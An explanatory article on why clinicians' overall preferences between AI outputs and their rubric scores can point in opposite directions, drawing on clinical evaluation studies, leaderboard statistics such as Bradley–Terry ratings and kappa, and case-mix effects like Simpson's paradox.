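# Why expert preference and rubric scores can disagree when judging AI outputs

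## Two ways experts judge AI outputs

Expert evaluation of an AI system means asking people with professional knowledge, such as physicians, how good its outputs are. Studies do this in two main ways: the expert says which of two outputs is better, or scores each output on a list of criteria. The results can point in opposite directions. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, had ten psychiatrists judge answers about an antidepressant from ChatGPT and from MIND, a model built for psychiatric patient education. The psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.6% of the time. Yet the scores that the same ten people gave for accuracy, completeness and safety average 2.62 out of 3 for MIND and 2.56 for ChatGPT. (The paper prints the three means for each model; the averages are simple arithmetic on them.)

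An *overall preference* is an expert's single judgement of which output is better, made without scoring separate criteria. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, and the *rubric average* is the mean of an output's scores on those criteria, weighted equally unless stated otherwise. A *reversal* occurs when experts prefer one output or model overall but the other has the higher rubric average.

### Overall preference

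MedArena, a website where clinicians compare language models on their own questions, is a typical case. The site sends a clinician's query to two models drawn at random from a pool of twelve and shows the replies side by side as Model A and Model B. The clinician may continue the conversation before choosing A, B, tie or neither. Clinicians can also explain their choice in a text box, but they did so for only 153 of the 1,571 votes that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed in *MedArena*. Most comparisons therefore consist of a query, two replies and a verdict, with no written reason. Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each comparison.

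Other studies fix the questions in advance, so every expert judges the same pairs. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) paired cardiologists' answers to 71 questions about cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, with answers from AmyloGPT, a version of ChatGPT that they had given the Japanese treatment guidelines. Thirteen physicians had to pick the better answer in every pair. This is a *forced choice*, a preference question that does not allow the answer "equally good", and the format may affect the verdict.

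In both designs, the source of each output is hidden from the evaluators, which is called blinding, but studies differ in how much they hide. Fujiki and colleagues did not tell their evaluators that an AI had written any of the answers, whereas the psychiatrists in the MIND study knew that language models had written all of them but not which model wrote which. Blinding can also fail when an output's style reveals its source. In one example from Fujiki and colleagues' paper, the cardiologist wrote two paragraphs and AmyloGPT produced six numbered points with headings. An evaluator who has used ChatGPT might well guess that an AI wrote the numbered answer.

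Randomising the order of the answers guards against a different problem, a tendency to favour whichever comes first. Fujiki and colleagues assigned the A and B labels afresh for each question. This tendency is easy to test in language models acting as judges, because a researcher can run the same comparison in both orders. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) did this for 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, returned the same combined verdict on every repeat of the procedure, yet swapping the order changed its choice in about 14% of pairs. Human experts may be more or less prone to this. Randomising the order doesn't remove the tendency from any single vote, but it stops it from systematically helping one model.

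The simplest way to turn votes into one number is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which experts prefer a model's output. The analyst must still decide how to count ties. Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 50% if a tie counts as no win, 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the analyst drops the ties. A win rate also pools the votes of people who may disagree. The ten non-specialists in the amyloidosis study preferred AmyloGPT in 81.1% of their votes, but individual physicians' rates ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%.

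Win rates become harder to compare when there are many models, because a model that happens to meet weak opponents will win more often. Leaderboards therefore tend to use the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena, the public site on which MedArena's design draws, ranks models this way in preference to averaging their win rates, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The method gives each model a single strength score and looks for the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then in the form given by Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*:

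P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to votes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians both vote between answers and score them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.82 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.53. The difference is 1.35, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.35)) is about 0.79, so Bradley–Terry predicts that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS in about 79% of comparisons between the two. The gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash is only 0.09, which predicts that clinicians would prefer the higher-ranked model just 52% of the time. Two models can therefore hold different ranks and be preferred almost equally often. Some leaderboards rescale the scores. MedArena's ratings, for example,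 lie around 1,000, so the differences between them can't be used directly in the formula.

Bradley–Terry ratings and win rates can rank models differently. On MedArena, OpenAI's o3-mini had a lower win rate than Llama 3.3 70B (35.3% versus 38.2%), but its rating is three points higher, a gap less than a tenth of the margin of error on either rating. Bradley–Terry ranks all models on a single scale, so it cannot represent experts favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also assumes that the comparisons are a fair sample, which is false if some models are judged mostly on hard cases.

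### Rubric scores

With a rubric, the expert reads an output and fills in a form, which may use a graded scale. Fujiki and colleagues asked cardiologists to rate accuracy, consistency with guidelines, validity of reasoning, completeness and absence of bias, each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). MOOVE's scale runs from −2 to +2, where −2 is a severe failure (dangerous or materially misleading), −1 means notable issues that could mislead, 0 is mixed, +1 is good with minor issues, and +2 is strong.

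Many studies collect both kinds of judgement in one sitting, and the order may matter. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three doctors and three patients chose the better of two answers, then scored both. A rater who has just picked an answer might score it generously to match that choice, which would make reversals look rarer than they are.

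Other rubrics replace the scale with yes/no criteria that carry points. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, allows up to 10 points for a criterion and deducts up to 10 for wrong or misleading content. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) details the similar structure of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health. Physicians write the criteria for each conversation, and a language model decides whether a response meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If a conversation has criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points and one penalty of 8, a response that meets the 10-point criterion and one 5-point criterion but incurs the penalty scores (15 − 8) / 20, or 35%. The overall result is the mean across conversations, so a conversation with thirty criteria counts no more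 than one with five. In both benchmarks, experts write and weight the criteria, and software does the marking. The difference in weights can by itself change which response wins.

Graded scores are usually combined into one number by averaging an output's scores across criteria, then across cases and raters. This treats the steps of the scale as equal. The psychiatrists in the MIND study answered 1 for "disagree", 2 for "unsure" and 3 for "agree", so if one agreed that an answer was safe and another disagreed, their average would be the same as if both were unsure. Fujiki and colleagues avoided this by reporting medians. In their study, preference votes and rubric scores agreed: the cardiologist evaluators preferred AmyloGPT in 83.6% of votes and gave it a median of 4 against 3 on all five criteria.

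A more serious weakness of averages, where safety is concerned, is that good scores can hide bad ones. An answer with +2 for accuracy, +2 for clarity and −1 for harmlessness still has a respectable average of 1.0. Some studies therefore also report a *failure rate*, the share of ratings on a criterion that fall at or below a level defined as unacceptable. On MOOVE that level is −1. Yan and colleagues counted scores below 3 on their five-point scale. They tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which averaged 4.12 for accuracy against 4.11 for specialist doctors, but 2.4% of ChatGPT's accuracy ratings fell below 3, compared with 1.1% of the doctors'. The gap was wider on MOOVE, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and a medical variant of Llama 3.3 averaged 0.92 and 0.93 for harmlessness but had failure rates of 7.2% and 14.8%, although clinicians did not judge the two models on identical cases.

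### Agreement between experts

Either procedure gives a steadier result if different experts would make the same judgement, which is called inter-rater agreement. The raw percentage of matching judgements can overstate this agreement, since two people who call nearly everything acceptable will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula as kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

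The correction for chance agreement can be large. Suppose two physicians agree on 85% of outputs. If each accepts half of all outputs, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each accepts 90%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which two physicians rated labels that GPT-5.2 had attached to health queries. They gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the ratings were. For comparison, ten physicians who marked AI answers to German clinical questions as correct or incorrect reached an average kappa of 0.612 in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026).

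### Three levels at which a reversal can appear

In the narrowest kind of reversal, a clinician votes for answer A but gives answer B the higher rubric average. Finding it requires both judgements from the same person on the same outputs. MOOVE has both for 5,168 comparisons, and Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians' votes rarely contradicted their own scores on any single safety-related criterion. The chosen answer had the lower harmlessness score in 4.0% of votes and the lower accuracy score in 2.1%. Not all of these cases are reversals in this sense, because an answer can score lower on one criterion and still have the higher average.

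When experts prefer one model over many cases but give the other a higher average score, as the psychiatrists did with MIND and ChatGPT, the totals don't show how many experts, if any, contradicted their own scores. Suppose an expert compares two models on ten cases, preferring model A six times and scoring it 0.1 higher each time, and preferring model B four times and scoring it 0.5 higher each time. Every vote matches the expert's scores, yet model A wins 60% of the comparisons and model B's average rubric score is 0.14 higher. This happens because the average includes the size of each difference and the vote count doesn't. Agreement between the totals doesn't show that experts were consistent either, since an expert could contradict their own scores on many pairs without changing the totals if half of those votes favoured each model.

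Across a whole leaderboard, preference and rubric averages can be compared by whether they rank the models in the same order. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* compared six models on 50 questions about heart failure and related disease, using six raters. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o took the top three places in that order on both measures. DeepSeek came fourth by mean score (3.79 out of 5) but last by preference, as the favourite in 9 of 300 evaluations. Claude had a lower mean score (3.72) but was the favourite in 22. This does not establish that raters would prefer Claude to DeepSeek head to head, because they named only one favourite out of six, and a model gets no votes for being second best.

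Judges can disagree on many individual replies and still rank systems in nearly the same order. Han and Kim compared their language-model judges with votes from members of the public on the same replies. Two of the judges matched individual votes poorly, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, but still ordered 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems as the voters had. Scattered disagreements can cancel out over many cases, but a consistent bias does not. Another judge in the study, with a kappa of 0.05, produced a ranking that bore little relation to the human one.

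Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) saw a similar gap with experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They compared expert rankings of AI-written research reports with an automated score that averages four criteria. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Tau was 0.40 for the order of the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the system-level tau to 0.70. Six systems make only 15 pairs, so one system that experts and the rubric rank differently can change the measured agreement for the whole leaderboard.

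## Clinical studies that collected both judgements

### The MOOVE leaderboard

MOOVE is by far the largest clinical source of both kinds of judgement. Elhassan and colleagues analysed 26,804 preference votes and more than 376,000 criterion ratings from over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The 9,236 prompts came from 76 specialties and ranged from short factual questions to full patient cases. The clinicians did not know which models had written the answers. The paper focuses on two criteria, harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (factually correct and in line with current guidelines).

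The paper concludes that preference is a poor guide to safety, as two models near opposite ends of its leaderboard illustrate. GPT-OSS 120B ranks first by preference, with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, the highest rate of any model. Llama 3.3 70B ranks eleventh of twelve, at −0.53 (−0.70 to −0.37), but its failure rate was only 6.8%. Llama also has the higher average harmlessness score, at 1.19 (1.10 to 1.28) compared with 0.82 (0.77 to 0.86) for GPT-OSS.

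The rest of the table doesn't follow this pattern. The paper's figure gives a Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 as Kendall's tau does, of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, which would be a strong relationship. Recomputing it from the twelve printed rows, with the most preferred model and the lowest failure rate each ranked 1, gives 0.06, or almost no relationship in either direction. The sign of the figure's value is also ambiguous. It means that preferred models fail more often if the correlation used rank numbers, but less often if it used Bradley–Terry scores.

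It doesn't show that preference and safety are unrelated, either, because with only twelve models the 95% interval around 0.06 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. The result also depends heavily on GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B. Without those two, the correlation rises to about 0.6, so among the other ten models, the ones clinicians preferred tended to fail less. The table does support the narrower claim that a high preference rank doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash has nearly the same preference score as GPT-OSS, but its failure rate is 7.2%.

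Even this comparison may be unfair to GPT-OSS, because different models answered different cases. Specialties chose models that suited their work, and only five of the twelve models received image cases such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the models often misread. Case mix affects failure rates more directly than it affects votes, because a vote compares two answers to the same case, while a failure rate rises when a model gets more hard cases. Images can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B both worked from text alone. Among the seven text-only models the correlation is −0.21, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

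Prompt length could also matter, since harmlessness failures were more common on longer prompts (36.9%) than on shorter ones (22.0%). But both rates are higher than any single model's rate in the main table, so the two analyses must differ in which ratings they count or how they count them. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy results also need caution. Its failure rate is 0.0%, but the interval around its mean accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32, past the scale's maximum of 2. An interval that wide suggests clinicians rated its accuracy on few answers.

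Elhassan and colleagues also built an adjusted leaderboard. They reversed each vote in which a clinician had chosen the answer that same clinician scored lower for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several models changed rank, though the team warns that the new order still reflects which cases each model received. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about preference and safety from 18,685 votes, but it used the same platform, so it isn't independent confirmation.

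### Two reversals on identical cases

Case mix can't explain a reversal if the evaluators judged both outputs on every case. Psychiatrists in the MIND study did this for 38 patient questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. They preferred ChatGPT in 57.6% of 380 judgements (p = 0.003, meaning that a split this uneven would be rare if they had no real preference). The 95% interval is about 53% to 63%, assuming the judgements are independent.

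In the study by Hish and colleagues, ChatGPT scored higher for accuracy (2.68 against 2.57), MIND scored higher for completeness (2.52 against 2.22), and their safety scores were level. MIND has the higher average because its lead on completeness is larger than ChatGPT's lead on accuracy. Hish and colleagues tested the difference on each criterion but not the difference in averages, which is 0.06 on a three-point scale and could well be chance.

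Hish and colleagues suggest that accuracy and completeness trade off, because a more detailed answer gives an expert more to object to. MIND's answers averaged 84 words and ChatGPT's 45. This trade-off would explain why each model scored higher on a different criterion, but not why the psychiatrists' votes followed the accuracy scores.

The other explanation they suggest is career stage. The four psychiatrists with less than five years' experience since certification chose ChatGPT 71.7% of the time. They wonder whether younger doctors are more used to ChatGPT's style or older doctors like more detail. The other six psychiatrists chose it about 48% of the time, so the overall preference for ChatGPT comes entirely from the younger group. Four people are too few to separate an effect of career stage from individual taste.

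The comparison also leaves out 12 of the original 50 questions because MIND replied that it had no answer to them. The results therefore show which answers psychiatrists liked when both models answered, but not which model would be more useful to a patient who might ask any of the 50.

A second reversal involves an AI scribe, software that drafts a medical note from a recorded consultation. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested a scribe made by Suki, a company that employed some of the authors. For each of 97 recorded visits across five specialties, a specialist who had not met the patient wrote a note from the same recording and transcript that the software used. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty scored both notes on ten criteria, without knowing where either came from, and said which they preferred or that they liked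 both equally.

The physicians' notes had a higher average rubric score than the AI notes, 4.25 out of 5 against 4.20 (p = 0.04). But reviewers preferred the AI note 89 times (47%) and the physician's note 74 times (39%). Palm and colleagues did not test this difference. Excluding ties, reviewers preferred the AI note 55% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 62%, so they may have had no overall preference.

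Reviewers found the AI notes more thorough (4.22 against 3.80) and better organised, but less accurate and much less succinct (3.72 against 4.40). Without the succinctness criterion, there would be no reversal, because the AI notes would have the higher average, 4.25 to 4.23. Palm and colleagues call for more research on how physicians balance thoroughness against succinctness.

The average also leaves out a separate yes/no question about hallucinations, which are content invented by the note's author. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes (p = 0.01), yet they leaned towards the AI notes. Within individual specialties, votes and criterion scores tended to favour the same type of note, so combining the specialties may have produced some of the reversal.

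### Lower ranks and near-ties

In the heart failure study, mean scores and first choices disagreed only in the lower half of the ranking. Three cardiologists and three medical students scored the models on nine criteria. Gemini led clearly on both measures, with a mean of 4.41 out of 5 and 131 of the 300 first choices. DeepSeek was chosen least often but had a higher mean than Claude and Sonar Pro.

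| Model | Mean score | Share of first choices (95% interval) | Ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.79 | 3.0% (1.6–5.6%) | 6.0% |
| Claude | 3.72 | 7.3% (4.9–10.9%) | 13.4% |
| Sonar Pro | 3.55 | 4.0% (2.3–6.9%) | 12.3% |

(The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat the 300 choices as independent.)

DeepSeek trails Sonar Pro by only three choices, too few to mean much. Its gap with Claude is harder to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that Claude's quality varied more. Its scores were more spread out, and it received more than twice as many low ratings as DeepSeek. A model that is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor can beat a consistently decent one when only the best of six answers wins.

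*Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* doesn't discuss this reversal. It describes preferences and ratings as strongly aligned, which is true of the top three models. Its criterion scores don't help explain the reversal, because they appear to mix human and automated ratings. The caption attributes them to human evaluators, but Claude's nine criterion scores average 4.15, well above the 3.72 the human raters gave it.

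Choosing a favourite also leaves no record of how bad the losing answers were. One model advised drinking plenty of water when asked about a sudden gain of five kilograms and swollen legs, which are warning signs in heart failure. Guidelines recommend restricting fluids. A rater who picked another model's answer would have voted the same way if the water advice had been safe but dull.

The study by Yan and colleagues, which used 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease, came closer to a tie. The three specialists and three patients preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors' in 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations (45.9% to 50.9%). They also gave each answer a single overall quality score, which averaged 3.98 (3.93 to 4.02) for ChatGPT and 3.95 (3.90 to 4.00) for the doctors. The votes favoured the doctors and the scores favoured ChatGPT, but chance could explain both differences.

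ChatGPT leads more clearly on the separate criteria. Its scores for accuracy, completeness and empathy average 4.13, against 3.99 for the doctors, and most of that gap comes from completeness. The paper is inconsistent on empathy, where the doctors did better according to the text but ChatGPT has the higher printed mean. If the two empathy means were swapped by mistake, ChatGPT's overall average would still be higher by about 0.09.

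The evaluators found ChatGPT's answers more complete but did not prefer them. One of the three specialists, who was also an author, called the answers superficial and criticised how they dealt with drug effectiveness and the timing of monitoring. An answer can have these faults even if it mentions every relevant topic.

The votes split evenly overall, but evaluators did see differences between the answers. All six chose ChatGPT's answer on 12 questions and the doctors' answer on 17. Random choices would have given each side only about four unanimous wins. Specialists scored the doctors' answers higher for accuracy, while patients scored ChatGPT's higher.

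### Studies in which both methods agree

Emergency physicians often open a case with a "one-liner", a short statement of the patient's history and current problem. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians compared one-liners written by physicians and by a language model for 99 visits. They did not know which was which. The model's summaries scored higher on all three criteria:

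- Accuracy: 4.18 against 3.40, a difference of 0.78 (95% interval 0.50 to 1.07).
- Completeness: 3.69 against 3.25, a difference of 0.44 (0.14 to 0.74).
- Clinical usefulness: 3.88 against 3.21, a difference of 0.67 (0.35 to 0.99).

The physicians also preferred the model's summary more often, in 50.5% of visits against 38.4% for the physician-written one, and rated the two as equivalent in the remaining 11.1%. They commented that the model's summaries were more inclusive and more neutrally worded, while the physician-written ones showed more sense of context but sometimes left out key details.

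The split in votes is close to the one in the AI scribe study, where 47% preferred the AI and 39% the physician. Yet the AI's average score was 0.63 points higher than the physicians' in the emergency department study and 0.05 points lower in the scribe study. The two studies used different criteria and evaluators, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the size of a gap in rubric scores is a poor guide to how people will vote.

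Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, found that preferences and scores agreed, with a much clearer loser. An impression is the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report. For 200 cancer scans, clinicians compared the original radiologist's impression with one from a model trained on the hospital's own reports and one from a general-purpose language model. The four radiologists who had written the originals chose their own impression 48.5 percentage points more often than the general-purpose model's. For three independent radiologists, the gap was 28.7 points. Both groups also gave the general-purpose model the lowest average score across completeness, correctness and conciseness.

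This agreement depends entirely on the rubric including conciseness. The general-purpose model's impressions were about twice as long as the others, and both groups of radiologists rated them the most complete. Their conciseness scores were 1.30 and 1.36 out of 3, while every other impression type scored at least 2.72. If the rubric had covered only completeness and correctness, the general-purpose model would have had the highest average in both groups, even though radiologists rejected it. In the scribe study, by contrast, removing succinctness would eliminate a reversal.

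The three oncologists, who use impressions to treat patients, had no significant preference. They scored different criteria, rating the general-purpose model's impressions slightly clearer but no more useful. The independent radiologists' individual preferences were also unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.67 for their conciseness scores but only 0.03 for their preferred impression.

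### Errors, trust and suitability for patients

Preference and average rubric scores can also agree but miss a difference that matters. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco asked 22 physicians to compare physician-written and GPT-4 Turbo discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays. Neither preference nor overall quality differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries scored higher for concision and coherence but lower for comprehensiveness, and the three scores averaged almost the same for the two versions (3.96 and 3.95 out of 5).

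The language model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries, and missing information accounted for most of the difference. The reviewers also rated the language model's summaries as potentially more harmful, although both scores were low (0.84 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7).

The study's design may explain why the language model's summaries did not lose votes for their extra errors. Only the 14 hospital physicians checked the summaries for errors against the patients' notes. The other eight reviewers were family doctors and nursing-facility physicians, who read summaries like these after a patient leaves hospital. They made half of the preference judgements without doing this check, and omissions are hard to notice in a text that reads well.

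Mehri and colleagues asked about trust instead of preference. Eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital assessed 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing their source. The median total for completeness, correctness and conciseness was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and the language model's. But both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the language model's in 85.3%. With most totals near the top of the scale, the rubric had little room to show a difference.

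A similar contrast appears in studies of AI-written chest X-ray reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which at least half of the raters judged the AI report equivalent or preferable to the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. These percentages are higher than a win rate would be because they count "equivalent" in the AI's favour. Both AI and clinician reports contained clinically significant errors. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites work by Tanno and colleagues that found 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original report.

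An expert's overall preference may also depend on whom the output is for. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) showed 20 physicians ten radiologists' reports alongside versions that ChatGPT had simplified for patients. The physicians knew which was which. They personally preferred the radiologist's version in 74% of evaluations, but in 81% they judged the simplified version better for patients.

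### How common reversals are

The table below sorts nine clinical comparisons, including the amyloidosis study by Fujiki and colleagues. A reversal counts as clear if the same evaluators judged both outputs on the same cases and their votes differed by more than five percentage points. This standard is lenient, since neither of the clear reversals is statistically secure on both measures.

| Result | Study | Overall preference | Average score |
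|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reversal | Hish and colleagues | ChatGPT 57.6%, MIND 42.4% | MIND 2.62, ChatGPT 2.56 (out of 3) |
| Clear reversal | Palm and colleagues | AI 47%, physicians 39% | Physicians 4.25, AI 4.20 (out of 5) |
| Weak: votes nearly tied | Yan and colleagues | Doctors 51.6%, ChatGPT 48.4% | ChatGPT 4.13, doctors 3.99 (out of 5) |
| Weak: lower ranks only | *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* | Claude 7.3%, DeepSeek 3.0% of first choices | DeepSeek 3.79, Claude 3.72 (out of 5) |
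| Weak: different cases | Elhassan and colleagues | GPT-OSS 0.82, Llama 3.3 70B −0.53 (Bradley–Terry) | Llama 3.3 70B 1.19, GPT-OSS 0.82 (harmlessness only, −2 to +2) |
| Agreement | *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* | AI 50.5%, physicians 38.4% | AI 3.92, physicians 3.29 (out of 5) |
| Agreement | Phadke and colleagues, independent radiologists | Original ahead of general-purpose model by 28.7 points | Original 2.75, general-purpose model 2.38 (out of 3) |
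| Agreement | Fujiki and colleagues, cardiologists | AmyloGPT 83.6%, cardiologists' answers 16.4% | AmyloGPT 4, cardiologists' answers 3 (medians out of 5) |
| Agreement: no difference | Discharge summaries in San Francisco | No significant difference | AI 3.96, physicians 3.95 (out of 5) |

Two clear reversals in nine comparisons is not an estimate of how often they occur. Papers that find a mismatch are easier to find because they tend to comment on it, as Palm and colleagues do, while authors whose results agree have little reason to raise the subject. But some reversals probably go unnoticed. The one in the MIND study appears only when a reader averages the criteria.

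Some studies collect both kinds of judgement but can't reveal a reversal. The physicians in Magni and colleagues' study scored only the AI-written reports. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians testing the hospital decision-support model gave blinded preferences between models but graded only one model's answers with the rubric.

In the clear reversals, the average rubric scores differed by only 0.06 on a three-point scale in one study and 0.05 on a five-point scale in the other. Where preference and rubric scores favoured the same output, the gap was at least 0.37. Nine comparisons are too few to establish a threshold, but a reversal seems much more likely when the two outputs have nearly equal rubric scores.

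## Reversals produced by pooling and chance

A reversal between two models can arise when an analyst averages scores from cases of unequal difficulty, or by chance when the models are close. This can happen even if no expert votes for one answer and scores the other higher.

### How averaging can put the worse model ahead

Suppose experts score models X and Y from 1 to 5. X is 0.2 points better than Y on both easy and hard cases, but the experts mostly see X on hard cases and Y on easy ones.

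| Model | Easy cases | Hard cases | Mean of all 100 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.6 (20 cases) | 3.4 (80 cases) | 3.64 |
| Y | 4.4 (80 cases) | 3.2 (20 cases) | 4.16 |

Y finishes 0.52 points ahead. Both models score 1.2 points lower on hard cases, and X's share of hard cases is 60 percentage points higher. This lowers X's average relative to Y's by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points, far more than X's 0.2-point lead. Even if only 60% of X's cases and 40% of Y's were hard, Y would still win by 3.92 to 3.88.

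Votes don't penalise X in this way, because both answers in a vote respond to the same case. Suppose experts compare X and Y only with a third model, Z, which averages 4.3 on easy cases and 3.1 on hard ones. X averages 0.3 points more than Z on both kinds of case and Y averages 0.1 points more, so X will tend to beat Z more often. A Bradley–Terry ranking would put X above Y while the rubric average puts Y above X, even if experts always vote for the answer they scored higher.

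This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern disappears or reverses when an analyst combines subgroups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Edward Simpson described it in 1951, about fifty years after Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed it. The entry includes an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower one in every age group. The paradox also applies to averages. In an example from *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (2019), Fred has a higher average mark than Jane in each year, but Jane has the higher average overall because she took most of her modules in the year with higher marks.

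The paradox can't occur if both models receive the same proportion of each kind of case. It also can't occur if X's average on its worst kind of case is higher than Y's on its best, because an overall average always lies between the subgroup averages. The risk is therefore greatest when difficulty varies more between cases than quality does between models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations on randomly generated data in which full reversals occurred less than 3% of the time, but the mix of cases on a leaderboard may be far from random.

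The mix of tasks can also change a preference ranking if a model is better than its rivals at some tasks and worse at others. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that model rankings in a leaderboard's data varied with the type of prompt, and that the data leaned heavily towards certain topics.

### Case mix on MOOVE

On MOOVE, the five models that received image cases have the lowest average accuracy scores, from −0.09 to 0.56, while the seven text-only models score from 0.92 to 1.67. The images were very hard. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to 86.9% of answers about ECGs, compared with 2.9% of answers about reproductive health.

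A rough calculation suggests that image cases could have substantially raised the failure rates of the five models that received them. Image cases made up 11.5% of contributions to MOOVE. If all twelve models gave equal numbers of answers, images would account for about 28% of those five models' answers. A model that failed 10% of text cases and 87% of image cases would then fail 32% overall. The five models' actual failure rates for accuracy were 26% to 42%. The effect may be smaller, because the paper also reports ECG failure rates for individual models of only 35% to 53%. If the model failed 45% of image cases instead of 87%, it would fail about 20% overall.

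Pooling also hides opposite correlations between preference and accuracy in text-only and image models. The rank correlation between preference and accuracy failures is 0.08 across all twelve models, −0.70 among the text-only models, and 0.70 among the five image models. A positive value means that preferred models fail less. Neither group is large enough to establish a relationship, and the text-only figure depends heavily on two Llama models with failure rates of 0.0%, at least one of which seems to be based on few ratings.

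Text cases also varied in difficulty, which matters for GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B because neither received images. In internal medicine, answers averaged 1.66 for harmlessness on prompts of up to 57 words and 0.15 on prompts of 58 to 114 words. The two models differ by only 0.37. If all their cases followed the internal medicine pattern, GPT-OSS would score that much lower if its share of longer prompts were 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. In geriatrics, though, answers to the longer prompts scored slightly higher. Elhassan and colleagues report prompt lengths by specialty but not by model, so the actual effect is unknown.

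The team concedes much of this. In a note to the main results table, they warn against reading it as a direct comparison between models, and in the limitations section they describe the model-level results as descriptive, not as controlled estimates of risk. In an appendix, they recommend that future analyses separate text from image cases. Yet in the discussion section they describe preference and safety diverging in a framework that holds "prompts, raters, and responses constant". That is true of a single comparison, in which one clinician votes on two answers and scores both, but not of the leaderboard.

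### How often votes contradicted scores

The single comparisons therefore give a fairer test of whether clinicians prefer unsafe answers. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one and how often it scored lower or tied. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tied | Chosen answer scored lower |
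|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

(The first two rows cover almost all of the 5,168 comparisons and the last two about 3,800.)

The paper emphasises that the chosen answer scored no higher than the other in 46.0% of votes for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy, and describes these votes as carrying "no positive safety signal". But most of them are ties, which don't contradict the clinician's preference. If a clinician gives both answers +1 for harmlessness, the vote has to depend on something else, such as completeness. Ties are also common on a five-point scale because it doesn't capture small differences. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the higher-scoring answer 93% of the time for harmlessness and 97% for accuracy.

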